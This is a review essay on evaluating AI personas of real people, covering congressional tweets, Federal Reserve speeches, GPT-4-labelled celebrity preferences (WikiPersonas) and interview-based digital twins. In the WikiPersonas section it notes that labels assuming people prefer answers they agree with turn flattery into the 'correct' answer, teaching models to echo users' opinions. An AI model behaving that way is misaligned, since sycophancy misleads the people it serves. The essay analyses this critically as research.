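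Li and colleagues checked the similarity ratings by showing people 300 pairs of answers and asking which was closer to the real one. When the judge had rated the two answers one point apart, people agreed with it only 45.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 74.5% for two points, 93.6% for three and 100% for four, though only about 21 pairs were four points apart. People also found the task hard, and the two annotators disagreed with each other on 91 of the 300 pairs. The average ratings of the methods in the table differ by less than half a point. An average over 30,000 questions can still be informative when individual ratings are noisy, but only if the errors do not favour one method.

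The check on contradictions was more encouraging. Human annotators agreed with the judge 88.3% of the time, but they saw its label and explanation before deciding whether the label was right, which probably increased agreement.

Models may find it difficult to judge how well an answer suits a person. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested them on a more basic task, identifying which character was speaking in a dialogue. People were right 90.8% of the time, and the leading models at the time did worse.

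### Are values easy to simulate or hard to contradict?

In InterviewSim, personas contradicted the record on fewer than 3.5% of questions about motivations and values, but on roughly 16% to 23% of those about social identity. If the lower rate reflects skill, it is good news for anyone who wants a model to represent a person's values.

A more mundane explanation is that questions about identity often have one precise answer, while an answer about what matters in life can be vague enough to fit almost anybody. When one person said they consumed about 800 milligrams of something a day and the persona said 100 to 250, the contradiction was obvious. But if a persona says that it values family and hard work, few interviews will contain anything that conflicts with it.

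The judge's instructions make contradictions rarer still. The judge must choose "neutral" when uncertain, must not count missing information as a contradiction, and must be lenient about opinions because these can change. These rules are sensible for checking facts, but under them a persona could get a contradiction ratio of zero by answering every values question with a platitude.

So the low rate is weak evidence of skill. Giving the judge a different person's real answers to similar questions could strengthen it. If those answers also contradicted the record only 3% of the time, the measure would not detect anything specific to the individual. If they contradicted it far more often, the personas' low rate would be stronger evidence of skill.

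### Tweets from members of Congress

Social media posts are shorter than interviews and far more numerous. Helm and colleagues built a database of more than 3 million posts from the official accounts of 1,171 members of Congress, going back to 2011. They used it to test whether a persona could write tweets that a computer could not distinguish from the member's own.

For each of 100 randomly chosen members, they took 200 tweets posted after 1 January 2023. They kept 100 as samples of the real thing. From each of the other 100 they gave the persona roughly the first 20 characters and asked it to complete the tweet. Then they converted all the real and generated tweets into embeddings and trained a simple classifier to separate them. Its accuracy gives the detectability score:

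detectability = accuracy / 0.5 − 1

A score of 0 means that the classifier did no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that it was always right. With no information about the member, the model averaged 0.57. Telling it the member's name reduced this to 0.49, and adding one related tweet from before 2023 reduced it to 0.24, which means the classifier was right 62% of the time. Two samples of a member's real tweets scored 0.10 against each other because they differ slightly by chance, so 0.10 is a fairer target than 0.

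Sixteen of the 100 personas reached the target for their own member. Helm and colleagues also report that 63 scored below the highest target for any member, but this standard is lenient because it holds every persona to the target of the member whose two real samples were easiest to tell apart.

The search for a related tweet may also have made the task too easy. The study describes it as finding the old tweet most similar to the target tweet, which suggests that the search used the target's full text and not just the opening that the persona saw. In one example that fits this reading, Representative Henry Cuellar's persona was given only "Today, I am pleased" and announced money for Gateway Community Health. The real tweet announced a grant to the same health centre, which a model is unlikely to have guessed from those four words.

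A persona's tweets can also be hard to tell from a member's real ones without taking the member's side. A real tweet by Representative Veronica Escobar began "Bills like these" and accused colleagues of peddling lies. Given the same opening, her persona called such bills a step in the right direction, though both versions read like tweets from a member of Congress.

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated Supreme Court justices, shows the same problem more clearly. People compared simulated questions with ones the justices really asked and picked the more realistic. The best simulator had a win rate of 55.6%, compared with 41.1% for the justices' own questions, partly because real justices also make dull procedural remarks. The researchers also had a lawyer either insert political provocation that clashed with the justice's known views or abandon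 the client and argue for the other side. A real justice would be expected to object to both, but the simulators objected less than 10% of the time.

### From posts to votes

Helm and colleagues also tested whether generated tweets could predict votes, which links the two kinds of record. For each of 13 House bills, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions. Each persona saw the member's most relevant earlier tweet and wrote 20 tweets in reply to each question. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the replies and used them to place the members on a map, with members whose personas gave similar replies close together. They predicted each member's vote from how the nearest members had voted on the same bill.

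| Method | Median accuracy across 13 bills |
|---|---|
| Most common vote | 62% |
| Map built from members' real tweets | 62% |
| Map built from generated tweets | 87% |
| Party-line rule | 88% |

Predictions based on the real tweets that the search found were no better than choosing the most common vote. The improvement came from the tweets the model generated after seeing the real ones. Helm and colleagues conclude that the model turned weak evidence into something more relevant to the vote. The model may have done this by recognising the member's name and recalling their party, which would also explain why the generated tweets did about as well as the party-line rule. The method needs other members' votes on the bill. The researchers also reported only the best of five settings for each bill, which they acknowledge makes the result look better.

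Their more interesting test concerned members who break with their party. Four of the bills later went to recorded votes in the Senate. Using only the House votes, the map predicted senators' votes with 94%, 73%, 74% and 70% accuracy, compared with 100%, 82%, 69% and 65% for the party line. The map did better on the two bills where the party line was least accurate.

Helm and colleagues then gave each senator a "flip score", which is higher the closer the senator is on the map to a House member of the same party who broke ranks. The share of senators who crossed party lines rose from roughly 10% at a score of zero to about a third at the highest scores. Some of this pattern comes from the bill rather than the senator, because a score of zero means nobody in the senator's party broke ranks in the House. Even so, the pattern suggests that posts may contain information about individuals that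 party labels miss. The evidence would be more convincing with more than four bills.

### Speeches by central bankers

Helm and Dassori applied similar methods to 17 of the 19 sitting members of the Federal Open Market Committee. They collected 883 speeches, testimonies, press conferences and meeting transcripts from 2006 to 2026. GPT-4o-mini extracted 24,333 short statements of the speakers' positions. The same model then played each member, using a biography and the few statements most relevant to the question.

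They added a second measure, identifiability. All 17 personas answered the same 30 questions on monetary policy, and a classifier tried to work out which persona had written each answer. For each persona,

identifiability = answers correctly attributed to the persona / all answers by the persona

Random guessing would give 1/17, or 0.059. With only a biography, the personas averaged 0.13, and five were below chance. With three retrieved statements, they averaged 0.48, and the lowest was 0.30.

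This shows that the personas differ from one another, but not that any of them resembles its member, because the classifier doesn't use the members' real answers. The persona of Jeffrey Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, was the easiest to identify, at 0.93, although it had the smallest record, 83 statements. Perhaps its answers were repetitive because they kept drawing on the same few statements. Helm and Dassori's own explanation is that the chair and governors have the largest records but tend to agree with one another.

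In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used a stricter check on personas of appeal judges, school board members and local councillors. They trained classifiers on real speech and used them to assess what the personas said. After training on meeting transcripts, the personas produced lines that sounded plausible for the right speaker 51% to 61% of the time. But when a classifier had to choose between everyone in the group, it picked the right speaker only 20% to 33% of the time, so many of the lines would have suited several people in the group.

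Helm and Dassori's personas scored 0.23 on detectability, close to the 0.15 that separates two samples of a member's real statements. The score is low partly because the persona saw the first half of each statement before completing it. When it saw only a quarter, detectability rose to 0.53. The score may also be low because the "real" statements seem to be the sentences that GPT-4o-mini extracted, often in its own words, which would mean the test partly compared GPT-4o-mini's output with more of its own output.

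The most useful test was whether the personas' answers could be used to rank members from dove to hawk. Helm and Dassori wrote five typically hawkish and five typically dovish sentences and used the sentences' embeddings to define a line between the two positions. They placed each persona on the line according to its answers and compared the resulting order with members' reputations in the news. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

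The personas scored 0.63, which means they put about 98 of the 120 possible pairs in the right order for the 16 members with a reputation to compare. The retrieved statements alone scored only 0.23 to 0.32. However, a plain average of everything each member had said, with no persona, also scored 0.63. Helm and Dassori reply that this is expected because a reputation is a kind of average over a career. That is fair, but it means this test gives no reason to prefer a persona to simple statistics on the person's words.

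A persona should have the advantage when circumstances change, because it can respond to them. Helm and Dassori told the personas the inflation rate, unemployment rate and interest rate before each meeting, and used the average hawkishness of their answers to predict the committee's decision. These predictions were right 69% of the time from 2022 to 2025. Asking the personas directly how they would vote gave the right decision only 53% of the time, and always predicting no change did so 47% of the time. Repeating the committee's previous decision was right more often than any of these, at 78%, but it misses every change of direction. The average hawkishness method predicted 29% of those changes but none of the six cuts.

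Questions about a member's priorities, such as how much weight to give unemployment, were nearly twice as good at recovering the hawk-dove order as questions about timing and tactics. This supports the case for using members' words as the standard, because a vote on interest rates is a tactical decision and doesn't record the priorities behind it.

### Which year's person?

When Barack Obama ran for president in 2008, he said that marriage was between a man and a woman. In May 2012 he said that same-sex couples should be able to marry. A persona of Obama that gives the first answer would match what he said in 2008 but not what he said in 2012, so a test item about his view needs a date to have a correct answer.

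Votes can also become outdated, but each vote is tied to one bill on one day. Interviews and speeches contain general statements that a retrieval system can easily reuse decades later. Helm and Dassori's system chose statements by their relevance to the question, without favoring recent ones, so a persona of a long-serving member in 2026 could answer with something the member had said in 2006.

Li and colleagues partly solved this by using older interviews to predict newer ones, but they acknowledge that their evaluation treats each person as static. The judge is also instructed to be lenient about changing opinions, so if someone has reversed a view and the persona still gives the old one, the judge may label the answer neutral. The contradiction ratio can therefore leave out this error, which a test of a person's current views needs to catch.

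Researchers also have to date each record by when it became public. The Federal Reserve publishes its meeting transcripts about five years after the meetings, so Helm and Dassori kept each transcript out of their historical test until its release date. When they used the meeting dates instead, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, because the personas could draw on words that nobody outside the committee could read at the time.

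Sometimes only an old record is available. The personas of three regional presidents, Mary Daly, Neel Kashkari and Thomas Barkin, relied entirely on transcripts that end in 2020, before inflation surged. Helm and Dassori left out Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, because the only speeches they could obtain dated from 2015 and 2016, when he held a different job, and they judged these too old to represent his current views. The same reasoning seems to count against records that end in 2020, although the three presidents held their current jobs at the time.

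How quickly a record becomes outdated probably depends on the subject. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) built personas from old surveys and compared them with Americans' answers in 2023. Personas from 2019 still matched the population well, but those based on people's behaviour in 2014 were out of date. Attitudes to privacy lasted better than behaviour, which changed along with technology. These results are for groups, and an individual can change much faster. But if the pattern holds for individuals, an old interview is better evidence of what someone cares about than of what they would do about a new problem.

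Updating the record may not be enough to solve this problem, even if it is done daily, as Helm and colleagues do with their database of tweets. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that a profile written in advance cannot capture how a particular person changes from one situation to the next, however detailed the profile or large the model, and that the model can only improvise a change that would fit anybody with that profile. The argument is about differences between situations rather than changes over time, but a politician's situation can also change over time, for example with a move from opposition into government.

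### Who wrote the words?

Public figures often do not write their own words. Aides draft speeches, staff run social media accounts, and ghostwriters produce memoirs. Helm and Dassori's dataset gives every passage a 100% probability of correct attribution because official records name the speaker, but the speaker may not have written the speech.

The Congress data have this problem because they come from official accounts and include reposts of other people's messages. One of the real tweets from Cuellar's account begins "Rep. Henry Cuellar (D-TX) briefly recounted his experience being carjacked", so he probably didn't write it himself. One of the tweets generated for Escobar begins as a repost of another member. A persona that imitates such an account well is imitating the writing of an office, possibly by several members of staff.

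An AI model may have written some of the text. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them, then applied it to written statements in the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish one. The results pointed to a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments from 2022 onwards. If a model wrote a politician's statement, the output of a persona built on a similar model will be hard to distinguish from it, and the low detectability score will reflect their common origin.

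How much authorship matters depends on what is being tested. A senator who lets an aide announce support for a bill has still publicly supported it, and voters can hold the senator to that. The statement is therefore reasonable ground truth for testing a persona's positions, even if the aide wrote it. It is much weaker evidence of how the senator reasons, and weaker still of personality, which are two of the main reasons for using words instead of votes. Unscripted interviews are better evidence of both. Li and colleagues excluded scripted monologues and kept only conversations in which the person alone answered an interviewer. A well-briefed guest can still recite lines somebody else wrote, but an interviewer can at least ask a follow-up question.

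## The case for letting a model label what famous people would prefer

Developers train models towards people's preferences using preference pairs, each consisting of a question, the answer someone preferred and an answer they liked less. Votes and interviews don't show which of two chatbot answers a person would like better.

Few public datasets link preference pairs to individuals. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes collecting them as exceedingly difficult and names Arena and PRISM as two of the few datasets that include several conversations with the same person. PRISM has at most six pairs per person, which Tang and colleagues consider too few for training. For WikiPersonas, they had GPT-4 label what 50 famous people would prefer. They reasoned that enough is publicly known about these people for GPT-4 to make educated guesses and for anyone to check them, which is impossible with an invented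 person.

### Building the dataset

Tang and colleagues started with 11 topics on which people differ, such as politics, diet, religion and sports. GPT-4 divided each topic into up to five categories and named a celebrity for each category. For diet, it chose Ellen DeGeneres (vegan), Gwyneth Paltrow (gluten-free), Megan Fox (paleo), Jennifer Aniston (Mediterranean) and Halle Berry (ketogenic).

For each person, GPT-4 then wrote 200 questions that they might ask an AI assistant. Half are personal questions, which suit that person's life and work. Joe Biden, for example, asks for a summary of the latest UN climate report. The rest are divergent questions, which everyone in a topic group asks, though each person should want a different answer. Everyone in the diet group, for example, asks for healthier versions of famous cuisines. Half of each kind went into training and half into testing.

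A small open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, wrote the answers without any information about who was asking, as if each person were a new user. Its answers to a question were at first nearly identical, so Tang and colleagues told it to list the kinds of people who might ask and write for one of them. They collected 50 answers per question and cut these to four in two steps:

- They scored each answer with a reward model, which predicts how much people in general would like it, and kept 20 with similar scores. This made it less likely that an answer would win just by being better written.
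- They sorted the 20 into four clusters by meaning and took one answer from each.

Finally, GPT-4 compared the four answers two at a time in a knockout contest, each time picking the one it judged the person would prefer. The overall winner became the preferred answer in the pair. The dataset cost about $500 in OpenAI fees, far less than it would cost to get 200 answers from a celebrity such as Beyoncé.

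Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the four answers differ mainly in content and hardly in style. The labels therefore give little information about whether someone likes short answers or a friendly tone, which are common reasons to prefer one chatbot answer to another.

### One label, step by step

The instructions to GPT-4 included a worked example about Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. LeCun is not one of the 50 people, but the example shows how GPT-4 was supposed to reason.

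1. LeCun asks about autoregressive language modelling, which means predicting text one piece at a time from what came before. Is it the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities?
2. Answer A is enthusiastic and calls the technique a significant part of AGI's future. Answer B calls it remarkable progress but only one piece of the puzzle.
3. LeCun has publicly argued that AGI will need a combination of techniques.
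4. The label is therefore B, with the explanation that LeCun would find A short-sighted.

Only the third step comes from the public record. The fourth step assumes that people prefer answers they agree with, but LeCun might well prefer A when preparing for a debate. Tang and colleagues gave the same example to the people who later checked GPT-4's labels, and told them not to "overthink" whether someone might want to hear an opposing view.

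This assumption also makes flattery count as the correct answer, so a model trained on such labels learns to repeat people's opinions back to them. Tang and colleagues themselves warn that personalisation can create an echo chamber.

GPT-4 had to choose one answer every time, picking at random if the two seemed equally good. The label B therefore means only that B seemed at least as good as the other answer, and LeCun might dislike both.

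### Training on the pairs

Tang and colleagues trained their models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. When the model also sees a description of the person, training minimises this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(w | p, x) / π₀(w | p, x) ) − β log( π(l | p, x) / π₀(l | p, x) ) ) ]

- x is the question and p is the description of the person.
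- w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one.
- π(w | p, x) is the probability that the model in training gives to writing w after seeing p and x.
- π₀ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. Comparing the two shows how far training has moved the model.
- β controls how much each movement counts. Tang and colleagues set it to 0.01.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(1) is about 0.73.
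- E is the average over everyone's pairs.

Tang and colleagues print the formula without σ, which is probably a slip, since the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The implied chance that the person prefers w is σ(0), or 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the first logarithm to 60 and lowers the second to −40. Changes of that size are plausible because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of words. The difference is 0.01 × 60 − 0.01 × (−40) = 1, so the implied chance that the person prefers w rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

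The description p matters because people grouped under the same topic disagree. A ketogenic recipe may be the preferred answer for Berry and the rejected one for DeGeneres. Without p, a shared model would be trained on contradictory preferences for the same question, which would roughly cancel out. With p, it can learn to recommend ketogenic food to people whose descriptions suggest they want it.

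### Three ways to personalise a model

Tang and colleagues compared three methods. The simplest is prompting, which adds information about the person to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The second trains a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model) for each person, using only that person's pairs and the same loss without p. The third trains one adapter on everyone's pairs and puts information about the person before each question.

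The score was the share of test pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, after adjusting for length. Guessing would score 50%. When prompted with two of the person's earlier questions and preferred answers, the model scored 49% on personal questions and 50% on divergent ones.

Separate adapters did much better, especially on divergent questions. Berry's adapter needed fewer than 20 pairs to beat the untrained model, while Donald Trump's needed 60. An adapter trained on one person was useless for predicting anyone else's answers to divergent questions.

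The shared model could be used for new people. The table shows its accuracy when Tang and colleagues trained it on ten topics and tested it on people from the eleventh.

| Information about the person | Personal questions | Divergent questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 52% |
| A meaningless tag | 56% | 53% |
| Earlier questions and preferred answers | 60% | 60% |
| Zephyr's description, inferred from earlier answers | 60% | 60% |
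| GPT-4's description, inferred from earlier answers | 61% | 64% |
| The person's name | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-4's description, written from the name | 63% | 67% |

The inferred descriptions were sometimes very wrong. Given four of the actor Ian McKellen's pairs, Zephyr invented a historian called Sarah Johnson who attends Roman re-enactments. GPT-4 inferred an older, possibly retired person with an interest in botany, and missed acting and gay rights. It did better with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom it described as progressive and possibly a policymaker.

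Personal questions were a weak test of personalisation. When Tang and colleagues gave the shared model a description of the wrong person, its accuracy on these questions barely changed. Adapters trained on one person also improved accuracy on other people's personal questions. On divergent questions, the wrong description made the model much less accurate, so those scores are better evidence that it was using information about the person.

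Ranking two finished answers is also different from writing a good one. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found that ranking accuracy was a very poor guide to how well a personalised reward model would steer a model's writing. So Tang and colleagues also had the models write answers to one personal and one divergent question for each of the 50 people. GPT-4 again played the person and chose between the models' answers. The table shows how often each model won, averaged over its three opponents.

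| Model | Without a description | With GPT-4's inferred description |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, prompting only | 48% | 42% |
| Shared model | 47% | 63% |

The shared model, given a description, beat Zephyr 64% of the time when Zephyr had no description and 58% of the time when it had one. With only about 100 questions, chance could easily explain the 58% but probably not the 64%. Giving plain Zephyr a description seemed to make its answers worse. Tang and colleagues left the separate adapters out of this comparison, so it does not show whether a shared model writes better answers than one trained on a single person.

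### Checking GPT-4's labels

Before labelling, Tang and colleagues checked questions for ten of the people and judged that public information could settle most of the questions. This shows that someone could verify the labels, but the check itself did not verify them.

To check the labels themselves, they recruited nine friends. Two annotators per person predicted the choices of five celebrities on ten questions each, after passing a two-question quiz or reading the celebrity's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often they agreed with GPT-4 and how well they agreed with each other. The second figure is Cohen's kappa:

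κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means that two people agreed no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed.

| Person | Agreement with GPT-4 | κ between the two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 95% | 0.74 |
| Halle Berry | 80% | 0.23 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 75% | 0.78 |
| Joe Biden | 70% | 0.17 |
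| Ellen DeGeneres | 70% | 0.52 |
| Average | 78% | 0.49 |

Trump's results raise the 78% average a lot. The annotators hardly agreed with each other about Biden, so their answers are weak evidence for or against GPT-4's. Ocasio-Cortez's results are the most worrying, because her annotators agreed closely with each other but less with GPT-4. Judging by the figures, both chose the answer GPT-4 had rejected on two of her ten questions. The sample is tiny, though, and several annotators found it hard to compare such long answers.

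Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the labels were right, because the annotators were also guessing. They had the same worked examples as GPT-4 and the same assumption that people like answers they agree with. They could also share GPT-4's factual mistakes. For example, GPT-4 chose DeGeneres to represent veganism, which she had given up, and the annotators' quiz tested whether they knew about her vegan diet.

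GPT-4 gave a short reason for each label, and Tang and colleagues found the two they published quite convincing. In one, GPT-4 rejected an answer for Biden because its confrontational tone did not fit his style. But a plausible reason is weak evidence that a label is correct. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared people's reasons for their design preferences with reasons a model generated for them. The people often talked about feelings, while many of the model's reasons read like impersonal guidelines.

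None of the labels came from the celebrities themselves. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting such labels in future work. They cite earlier research in which GPT-4 predicted people's preferences about as well as another human could, but less reliably than the people themselves.

### The problem of circular labels

A model's score on WikiPersonas measures how well it matches GPT-4's labels of what a person would prefer. Suppose those labels wrongly imply that Berry wants every recipe to be ketogenic. A model that makes the same mistake would then score higher than one that represents Berry more accurately. GPT-4 also chose the people, wrote the questions, produced the best of the inferred descriptions and judged the final contest, so nothing in the process would reveal the error.

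Tang and colleagues reply that the shared model had no shortcut, and that GPT-4's descriptions helped only because they were better. They have a point, because Zephyr wrote the answers, so the model could not rely on recognizing GPT-4's style. But a description may also help because it contains the same stereotypes as the labels.

One of Tang and colleagues' results suggests that the labels reflect GPT-4's general standards for a good answer as well as the celebrities' preferences. After training, the shared model improved on tests of safety and factual accuracy whichever person's description it received. The researchers think the improvement probably came from GPT-4's labels.

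In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias. They trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same large models judge the results. Their score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student 62% and the other gives it 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 12/50, or 24%. GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 24% to 28%, depending on the student, while GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias. The bias was worse on subjective questions, which is a concern for a dataset about personal taste. But these students learned from whole answers, while GPT-4 gave WikiPersonas only labels and descriptions, so the bias there could be much smaller.

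### What the labels can still test

Tang and colleagues argue only that their personas should be consistent, and that public information makes it possible to check whether a model has inferred a sensible description. They do not claim that the personas are faithful to the real people, but the personas can still be used to compare training methods. If GPT-4's version of Berry consistently prefers certain answers, a method that learns the pattern from a few examples is better at learning preferences than one that does not, whether or not the real Berry has the same preferences.

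This defence works well for the finding that a shared model benefits from a description. Zephyr's descriptions also helped, raising accuracy on divergent questions from 52% to 60%, so the benefit does not depend on GPT-4 writing both the descriptions and the labels. The further rise to 64% with GPT-4's descriptions is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 also wrote the labels. The defence does not support the claim that a model scoring 64% can predict what the real Berry would like 64% of the time. A newer labeller than GPT-4 would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but the score would still measure agreement with a model.

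Nobody seems to have released a later dataset in which a model labels chatbot answers for named real people. Researchers who want many such labels usually invent the people. *Drift* (2025) defends this by arguing that testing must use exactly the same criteria as labelling, which is hard to ensure with real people. An invented person also has no real preferences, so the labels can't get them wrong, but nobody can check the labels against them either.

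A model asked to play many different people may also make them too similar. *PersonalLLM* (2024) created simulated users by mixing the scores of several reward models in different proportions, and found that a model prompted with personas produced preferences only half as diverse as those users' preferences. Tang and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing people who were likely to disagree.

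*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict people's real choices. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose one answer or neither. With no information about the annotator, four now-outdated models predicted these choices with 50% accuracy for helpfulness and 45% for harmlessness, where random guessing would score 33%. The setup He and colleagues recommend adds eight of the annotator's earlier choices and spoken explanations, and it reached 56% and 58%. But they found no significant advantage over a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent choice.

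GPT-4 may do better with celebrities, because the models in this study had no public record to draw on. WikiPersonas still has a weakness, because GPT-4 had to give every celebrity a preference on every question. The annotators in this study chose neither answer 31% of the time for helpfulness and 44% for harmlessness.

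## The case for asking the person instead

Only Halle Berry can say whether GPT-4 has correctly guessed which recipe she would prefer. This is the argument for first-party answers, which a person gives for the purpose of the test. Votes and interviews are weaker evidence of a person's views, because a senator casting a vote or a film star promoting a film isn't trying to tell a researcher what they think. A researcher who asks directly can also choose the questions, ask everyone the same ones and repeat them later.

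The person has to answer before seeing the persona's answer, or they may accept one they would not have given. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), 88 online workers each answered the questions on which a model of them had made its most confident predictions, and only then saw those predictions.

### Self-consistency and normalised accuracy

To allow for people who change their answers, researchers ask the person the same questions twice and divide the persona's accuracy by the person's self-consistency:

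normalised accuracy = share of answers the persona matches / share of their own earlier answers the person matches

Suppose a persona matches 68% of someone's answers, and the person repeats 80% of their own answers when asked the same questions two weeks later. The normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 85%, but the persona still gets 32% of the questions wrong.

Researchers often treat self-consistency as a ceiling, but a model can exceed it. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions slightly at random, giving their usual answer with probability p each time. They match themselves when they give the usual answer twice or the unusual one twice, so

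self-consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

If a person gives their usual answer with probability p = 0.887, their self-consistency is 0.80. A model that always gives the usual answer is then right 88.7% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 111%. The persona that matched 68% of answers scores 85% when divided by self-consistency, but 77% when divided by 88.7%, the more realistic maximum.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

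The best-known use of this measure is a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, following a script that ran from their childhood to their views on current issues and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), completed a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

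A persona received the interview transcript and had to answer the survey as that participant. To prevent it from copying answers from the transcript, Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped. They scored the personas against people's first set of answers and used the second set to measure how consistent people were with their own earlier answers.

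The study's first release, in 2024, became famous for a normalised accuracy of 85%. In November 2026 Park and colleagues reran the personas on Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the raw accuracies in the first column below. The other two columns are calculated from those accuracies. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between always guessing the most common answer (59.3%) and people's consistency with their own answers (79.5%).

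| Method | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Persona from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Persona from a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Persona from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Persona from other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Persona from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
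| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A rule that uses no information about anybody gets a normalised accuracy of 75%, so 87% is much less impressive than it sounds. The last column is a better guide. On that measure, demographics barely help, while the interview takes a persona halfway from knowing nothing about the individual to predicting their answers as well as their own earlier answers do.

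The interval between the two surveys also affects the normalised score. For 108 of 131 questions, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than an earlier reliability estimate based on interviews two years apart. If Park and colleagues had waited two years, participants would probably have been less consistent, and the same personas would have had higher normalised scores without getting any more answers right.

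The personas got some answers right by finding them in the interviews rather than predicting them. Even after the overlapping questions were removed, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Using such information is a legitimate way to represent someone, but it works only if the interview touched on the subject.

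The interviews did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the personas' choices were off by 0.27 on average with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the interview and survey answers added. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. So a good match with a person's own answers may not extend to their behaviour.

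Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the study afterwards.

### Digital twins of survey participants

Other researchers use long questionnaires instead of interviews to build personas, which they call digital twins. For the main public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions and repeated 88 of the questions at least two weeks later. Participants matched their own earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.7%, with partial credit for near misses. The twins scored about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own score.

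Toubia and colleagues had not compared the twins with personas built from demographics alone, so their result was weaker confirmation of the 85% figure than it seemed. Peng and colleagues made this comparison in 19 new studies with the same participants and found that adding the rest of the 500 answers to the demographics barely improved accuracy. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no information about the person (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252).

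Peng and colleagues also explain how the extra answers could improve the correlation between twins and people without improving accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins put the two people in the right order, which helps a researcher who wants to know which of them feels less in control, but every answer from either method is still one point off.

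Park and colleagues' 2026 results are more encouraging. Their demographic personas agreed with a generic persona on 75% of answers and with the real participant on only 61%, which is the problem Peng and colleagues described. When the interview and survey answers were added, agreement with the generic persona fell to 64% and agreement with the participant rose to 73%.

The newer model may explain some of the difference, since Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but they also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the correlation never rose above 0.23. A more likely explanation is how closely the record matched the questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a survey of attitudes from an interview about people's lives and from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues used personality scales and reasoning tests to predict views on matters such as hiring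 algorithms. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be a poor way to predict someone's exercise habits. For now, a persona can represent an ordinary person's attitudes fairly well if it has their views on closely related subjects, but hundreds of answers on other subjects add little to what it can predict from their age, education and politics.

### Brazilian voters and their candidates' programmes

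Choosing between policies is closer to what a political persona has to do. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers visited a website that showed them pairs of policies from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They picked the policy they preferred in each pair, making 8,719 choices among 67 policies. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo published the experiment in 2024. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes it again as part of a plan to let software agents express citizens' views between elections.

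The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from descriptions that included details such as age, sex, education and political orientation. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They compared the models with a "bundle rule", the party-line rule applied to voters, which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose between a policy in Lula's programme and one outside it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule could not make a prediction, but the models were right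 65% to 77% of the time.

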